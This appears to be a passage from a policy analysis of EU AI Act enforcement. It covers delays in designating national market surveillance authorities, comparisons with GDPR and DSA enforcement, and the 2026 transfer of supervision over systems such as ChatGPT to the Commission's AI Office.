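CMS accepts that a single regulator would be simpler, but argues that AI makes this impossible because banks, insurers, hospitals and manufacturers all use it. On this view, a supervisor can't regulate a bank properly while ignoring the software that decides who gets a loan, and it would be odd to ask a general AI agency to judge the safety of a lift.

CMS counts around 2,000 MSAs, plus 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Its list includes the Hellenic Recycling Agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. The system will probably be less chaotic than these figures make it look, because most of the 2,000 are existing product authorities that become responsible for AI only when it appears in the goods they already inspect. Many may rarely see a case. CMS still expects some contradictory interpretations in the first years, and it doubts that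 most of these bodies could understand source code, which they can demand under certain conditions.

The argument from sector expertise is strong for products and banks but weaker for hiring, education or welfare, where often no product inspector has relevant knowledge. A state could leave medical devices and lifts with their present authorities and still put most standalone systems under one well-staffed body. Spain's draft law comes close to this, as it would give a dedicated AI agency responsibility for most of the bans, the transparency rules, and high-risk uses including employment and education.

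Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, also start from the number of authorities but propose a technical remedy. They argue that enforcement will be feasible and affordable only if companies and regulators develop suitable procedures, skills and tools, including AI tools. Hundreds of national authorities must exchange information about risks, incidents and corrective measures. AI could help them communicate, process information about how companies design and use their systems, and prepare regulatory action. Companies could use similar tools to monitor risks and write documentation.

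A market surveillance authority with a few specialists could use AI to handle the volume of work, for example by searching thousands of pages of documentation or spotting that complaints in three countries concern the same product. But someone must still check the results, so the authorities with the fewest experts might benefit least. If companies also use AI to produce their paperwork, regulators may receive more of it. Better tools also would not help where an authority prefers not to investigate.

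### Designation since 2025

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, but only Denmark and Lithuania had legally done so by then. Pinto searched government websites, draft laws, press articles and legal blogs between February and July 2025, using machine translation where necessary. By 23 July, 13 states had announced nothing and 21 had not sent an implementing bill to parliament. Pinto attributes the delays to disputes between agencies (as in France), slow legislatures (as in Luxembourg) and political circumstances such as Germany's early election.

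Pinto could examine at least an outline of the planned system for the other 14 states, although the German document was an unofficial draft and the Bulgarian one came from a minor party. The states planned between 1 and 13 MSAs each, and France later announced 17. Nine of the 14 gave their data protection authority a role as an MSA, while the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland left theirs out entirely. A company that sells the same hiring tool across the EU could therefore face a privacy regulator in one country and a telecoms regulator in another.

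In March 2026 Marcelin found that the European Commission's official list gave contact points for only 8 of the 27 member states. The Commission had marked three of these, in Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting final adoption. The count somewhat overstates the delay because the list lagged behind national law. Denmark and Finland were missing from it even though their laws had already taken effect.

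The Future of Life Institute looked directly at national decisions and, on 17 June 2026, counted 9 states that had designated both an MSA and a notifying authority, the body that approves and monitors notified bodies. Another 12 had a pending bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities, and 6 had designated neither. Austria, whose authority handles the biased hiring tool in the earlier example, was among the six. Portugal had announced an MSA but no notifying authority.

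All 27 states had by then named their fundamental-rights bodies. But since the July 2026 amendment, these bodies have to request documents through a market surveillance authority. Where a state has not appointed one for standalone systems, an equality body that wants to examine a hiring tool may not know where to send its request.

A more recent survey, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), is harder to interpret. Written for the ADAPT Centre, an Irish research centre, it maps authorities in the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Its database, as described on 1 September 2026, contains 72 bodies, including 41 market surveillance authorities, and uses primary sources such as laws and decrees for 60 of the 72. It classes 67% of the countries as "federated", meaning that they spread supervision across several sector authorities, and about 27% as centralised.

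The total of 41 can't cover every MSA, since Ireland alone has designated 15. It is also far below CMS's 2,000, presumably because CMS counts all existing product inspectors. The centralised group includes the Netherlands, although a Dutch draft law from April 2026 proposes ten sector authorities. Cabas Arráiz's finding that most countries divide the work agrees with Pinto's, but the survey doesn't reliably show how many authorities are ready to act.

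Supervision can have gaps even after a state formally designates its authorities. The Future of Life Institute counts Denmark among the nine states with clear arrangements, because a 2025 law named three market surveillance authorities. Yet when the Act's transparency rules took effect in August 2026, Denmark had not decided who would supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A government bill had lapsed because of the March election. The chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council objected that people who find an unlabelled deepfake have no real way to complain. Danish industry also protested, because companies had to obey the rules without an authority to advise them.

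### National enforcement so far

No fine or corrective order by a national MSA under the Act appears to have become public by early December 2026, though smaller cases may have escaped notice. The most prominent enforcement activity has come from the Commission, which questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk reports. Euronews covered those incidents in October 2026 under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*.

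The lack of national cases is weak evidence against the MSAs, because the high-risk requirements don't apply yet, and some states have no authority in place even for the bans and transparency rules that already apply. Postponing the high-risk rules for standalone systems gave these states 16 more months to appoint authorities and find people who can examine systems such as hiring tools.

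## Comparisons with GDPR and DSA enforcement, and the 2026 transfer of powers to the AI Office

National authorities have barely begun enforcing the AI Act, so scholars who want evidence of how enforcement might go wrong look at two older laws. The GDPR has applied since 2018. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, has applied to the largest services since August 2023, and the European Commission supervises those services itself. In July 2026 lawmakers brought part of the AI Act's enforcement closer to the DSA's by giving the Commission's AI Office sole charge of certain AI systems, including ChatGPT.

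### Three ways to divide the work

In *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe’s Digital Rulebook* (2025), De Gregorio and Demková compare how far the GDPR, the DSA and the AI Act centralise enforcement. The GDPR relies on national data protection authorities. Under the DSA, each state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator for ordinary online services, while the Commission handles platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. De Gregorio and Demková saw the AI Act, as it stood in 2025, as the more decentralised choice.

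| | GDPR | DSA | AI Act since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads a cross-border case** | The authority of the company's main EU establishment | The coordinator of the company's home country, or the Commission for the largest services | Nobody among the national authorities; the AI Office alone for the systems it supervises |
| **Who can overrule a national authority** | The EDPB, by binding decision | Nobody directly, but the Commission can ask a coordinator to review a case | The Commission, if the authority has restricted a system |
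| **What a complainant can demand** | An investigation, a reply, and a court remedy if the authority does nothing | A hearing and information on the complaint's progress | Only that the authority take the complaint into account |
| **What the Commission does itself** | Very little in individual cases | Supervises the largest platforms and search engines | Enforces the rules on general-purpose models and, through the AI Office, supervises some systems |

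De Gregorio and Demková care about complaint rights partly because these rights affect whether courts get involved. They call the GDPR the most "judicialized" of the three laws. Under the DSA and the AI Act, people can still use ordinary national procedures, but courts have such a small role in the design that judges may get few chances to apply the technical rules. This objection seems stronger for the AI Act than for the DSA, which lets users claim compensation and take disputes to certified out-of-court bodies.

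Companies can go to court under all three laws. A company that the AI Office fines can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine. Case law on the AI Act may therefore come mostly from companies that think an authority went too far, and rarely from people who think it did too little.

### The GDPR's record

Critics of GDPR enforcement usually have Ireland in mind. Many of the largest US technology companies have their main EU establishment there, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads the cases against them. In three of the best-known cases, other authorities objected to its draft decision and the EDPB made it go further:

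| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy information (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook's personalised advertising (2023) | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook's data transfers to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the Irish authority had also accepted Meta's legal argument for using people's data, but the EDPB rejected it. The case took more than four and a half years from complaint to decision. In January 2025, the EU's General Court confirmed that the EDPB can order a lead authority to widen an investigation, a power the AI Board lacks.

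Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, links the GDPR's inconsistent application to its reliance on national authorities. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello, in *The Decentralisation of EU Digital Regulation*, go further and call the GDPR's structure "wholly unsuitable" for effective enforcement. That is too harsh on the EDPB. The one-stop shop produced weak draft decisions in these cases, but it required the Irish authority to share them with its counterparts, and the final decisions were much stricter.

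The criticism of delay is harder to answer, and lawmakers have accepted it. From April 2027, a new GDPR procedural regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, will normally give a lead authority 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The AI Act still sets no deadline for market surveillance authorities to finish an evaluation.

Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello also say that the AI Act builds on the GDPR's blueprint. The Act does share the GDPR's general structure of national authorities under a board. But lawmakers left out the lead authority, which caused most of the delay in GDPR enforcement, and the board's power to make binding decisions, which corrected the results.

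### Forum shopping without a lead authority

De Gregorio and Demková list forum shopping (choosing a country for its regulator) among the failings of the GDPR's one-stop shop, and fear that uneven enforcement will encourage something similar under the AI Act. For systems that remain under national supervision, the risk looks smaller than it was under the GDPR.

As in the hiring tool example, a market surveillance authority can act on its own territory without waiting for the provider's home country. A company that moves to a lenient country can still face an investigation in every other country where it sells. This also addresses much of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties' 2022 warning about where foreign providers would appoint their representatives.

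The home country still matters for evidence. An Austrian authority can ban a Portuguese tool in Austria, but it can't send its own inspectors into an office in Lisbon. It needs the Portuguese authority's help for that, which is not guaranteed. Remote access to documentation and data sets should reduce this problem, at least when the company cooperates.

With no lead authority, several countries may also investigate the same product. Something similar happened under the GDPR to Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. It had no EU establishment, so it had no lead authority under the GDPR's one-stop shop. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. *Decentralized but Coordinated*,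 a book chapter with case studies of Clearview and Meta, finds persistent shortcomings in GDPR enforcement that recent EDPB initiatives have not fully addressed.

The AI Act's rules should reduce wasted effort by national authorities. An uncontested national ban extends to the other member states, and an authority setting a fine must consider any fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same infringement. Authorities can also run joint investigations, with the AI Office coordinating, into high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in at least two member states.

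The authorities are more likely to fail by each waiting for another to act. No rule assigns a case to a particular authority, and a market surveillance authority with a handful of specialists has little reason to spend its budget on a product that 26 others could examine. The GDPR at least makes clear which authority should lead, even if that authority may be slow.

### Several regulators for one system

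A hiring tool can also fall under several laws within one country. In October 2023, Hajduk warned in *AI Act and GDPR* that the European Parliament's version of the draft would give data protection authorities and AI authorities overlapping powers. They might interpret the same question differently, or punish a company twice for the same conduct. He also expected authorities to approach AI from the perspective of their original field. The draft required them to cooperate, but it didn't make clear when or how, or what would happen if they didn't.

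In July 2026 lawmakers added a duty to cooperate, which partly addresses his criticism, but they still have not specified any consequence for an authority that ignores it.

A year later, Hajduk was more optimistic about overlap. De Hert and Hajduk (2024), in *EU cross-regime enforcement, redundancy and interdependence*, argue that it can strengthen the protection of fundamental rights because authorities with different tools can support each other's work. They rely on a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice let Germany's competition authority consider whether Meta had breached the GDPR, provided it cooperated with the data protection authorities. The judgment suggests that a second regulator can be useful when the first is slow. A second regulator doesn't help, though, if neither has the staff to take the case. De Hert and Hajduk accept that the EU still lacks a mature framework for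 this kind of cooperation.

Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello tracked how all 27 member states had implemented four digital laws, including the DSA and the AI Act, up to March 2026. Every state had changed at least five national laws as a result, and in Germany the DSA alone affected more than 30. National legislators wrote their most detailed rules on punishment and gave less attention to everything else. Early AI Act legislation shows the same pattern, focusing on market surveillance authorities and giving little attention to fundamental rights impact assessments or civil society. They conclude that enforcement tends to drift back to the national level whatever model the EU chooses.

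The Commission can bring infringement proceedings against member states that breach EU law. By the end of 2024 it had opened DSA cases against 13 states, and in May 2025 it took five of them to court. Ribera Martínez and Calderón Argüello found no infringement case under the AI Act, although several states had missed the deadline for appointing their market surveillance authorities.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees with most of these critics about what needs fixing. In *Ex machina*, her 2022 article on the draft, she saw excessive demands as its main fault. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022), which cites her, instead criticised the draft for leaving sanctions to the member states and not stating when, where and how authorities should carry out market surveillance. If Raposo is right, more active regulators could do more harm than good. Lawmakers partly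 conceded her point in 2026, when they wrote that compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, but they blamed delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities rather than the strictness of the requirements.

### What the AI Office took over

Söderlund and Larsson's *Enforcement Design Patterns in EU Law* (2024) treats centralised and decentralised enforcement as two patterns, each with its own problems. De Gregorio and Vicinanza's *The Enforcement of European Digital Regulation* considers three ways to improve enforcement: better voluntary coordination, a general EU law on enforcement, or an EU-level enforcer for particularly important cases. The 2026 amendment takes the third approach for a limited group of AI systems.

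Under the 2024 text, the AI Office could already supervise a system if one company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. The European Union's amended Article 75 makes the Office "exclusively competent", which shuts national MSAs out of enforcement against the providers. It covers:

- systems that a model's developer, or another company in the same group, has built on that model;
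- systems that are, or form part of, a platform or search engine in the DSA's top tier.

National authorities keep the systems in the first category that are related to regulated products or used for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. They also keep systems "provided by" police, border authorities and financial institutions, insofar as these fall under Article 74(6). The cross-reference is puzzling, because Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions. Read literally, it could leave police and border systems with the AI Office.

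The exception also covers only systems that the police themselves provide. If a model developer sells the police a tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the police. Supervision is split the same way when an employer uses a developer's hiring tool, so a national authority investigating the employer may trace a problem to software it has no power to correct.

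In their January 2026 opinion on the proposal, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asked lawmakers to exclude the EDPS's supervision of EU institutions from the AI Office's remit. The final preamble excludes it.

Article 75a gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority and spells out some of them. The Office can demand information, inspect premises, question staff, and order a company to explain its system or preserve data. Under the articles that follow, it can make a company's promises legally binding and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that the company resists. It can also fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including provisions not on the Act's ordinary list of finable breaches.

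The Office also takes charge of third-party conformity assessments for the systems it supervises, although notified bodies carry them out on its behalf. This removes most of the scope for providers to choose a lenient assessor, but the Office may later have to investigate a system that it approved.

### ChatGPT under two laws

In a press release of 31 August 2026, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, it was the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier, which now has 28 members. The AI Office was already responsible for ChatGPT by then, because OpenAI develops both ChatGPT and the models behind it.

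Suppose Spain's market surveillance authority suspects that ChatGPT lacks reasonable safeguards against making fake nude pictures of real people. The Act bans systems with this defect from 2 December 2026. If the provider were an ordinary one, the authority could investigate, order a correction within weeks and, if that failed, take the system off the Spanish market. Because the provider is OpenAI, it must instead send the AI Office a reasoned request through Spain's single point of contact, setting out the facts, the rules at issue and its grounds for suspicion.

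The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, but it need only state that it intends to use its powers or explain why it does not. If it goes ahead, it must keep Spain informed, give OpenAI its preliminary findings and let the company respond before deciding. There is no deadline for the decision. The Office could order ChatGPT off the market across the Union without any national authority's consent.

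From January 2027 the DSA will also require OpenAI to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT poses, including risks to fundamental rights and minors. Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* points out that the company will have to publish a repository of its advertisements and let researchers, including some at non-profits, use publicly accessible data on its interface. Journalists and campaigners may therefore learn more about ChatGPT through the DSA than through the AI Act.

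If an AI system is part of a very large search engine, the amendment's preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the starting point for assessing the system. The DSA team may ask the AI Office for an opinion. But evidence gathered under one law can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Two teams within the Commission could therefore investigate the same ChatGPT feature and need OpenAI's permission to use each other's evidence.

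### What the transfer improves and what it makes worse

The change addresses several of the critics' concerns about the largest AI developers. One specialised office can judge ChatGPT more consistently than 27 sets of authorities, and OpenAI gains nothing by basing itself in a lenient member state. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* contrasts central enforcement with the fragmentation that slowed the GDPR, and offers the DSA as the closest precedent. That precedent is only moderately encouraging, because although the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, it took two years to impose its first DSA fine, of €120 million, in December 2025.

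Affected people gain little from the transfer. They can complain to the AI Office but still have no right to a reply. If the Office closes a formal investigation without finding a breach, it must adopt a decision and apparently publish it. This is more than the Act requires of a national authority that drops a case, but the duty doesn't apply if the Office never opens a formal investigation.

The transfer also removes a safeguard for the systems it covers. Another country's authority can step in when a national MSA does nothing about an ordinary system, but no MSA can act against OpenAI under the AI Act if the AI Office does nothing about ChatGPT. A government could sue the Commission in the EU courts, but that would be slow for a single product. Data protection authorities can still act, as Italy's did when it suspended ChatGPT in 2023, but only against breaches of data protection law. The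 AI Act now makes one authority responsible for these systems, as the GDPR does in cross-border cases, but has no body like the EDPB to correct that authority.

Much therefore depends on the Office's staff. The amendment promises it "adequate resources" and calls for enough permanent experts, but gives no number and leaves funding to the EU's budget process. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is recruiting. The Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules, but only after it has won a case. Under the DSA, by contrast, the largest services pay an annual fee towards their own supervision.

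The Office's independence is also in doubt, because it belongs to the Commission, which promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States. The EU's Charter guarantees the independence of data protection authorities, but not of the officials who now supervise ChatGPT. Weeks after the fine against X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA, from entering the country. The Commission may not give in to such pressure, and may resist it better than a small state could.
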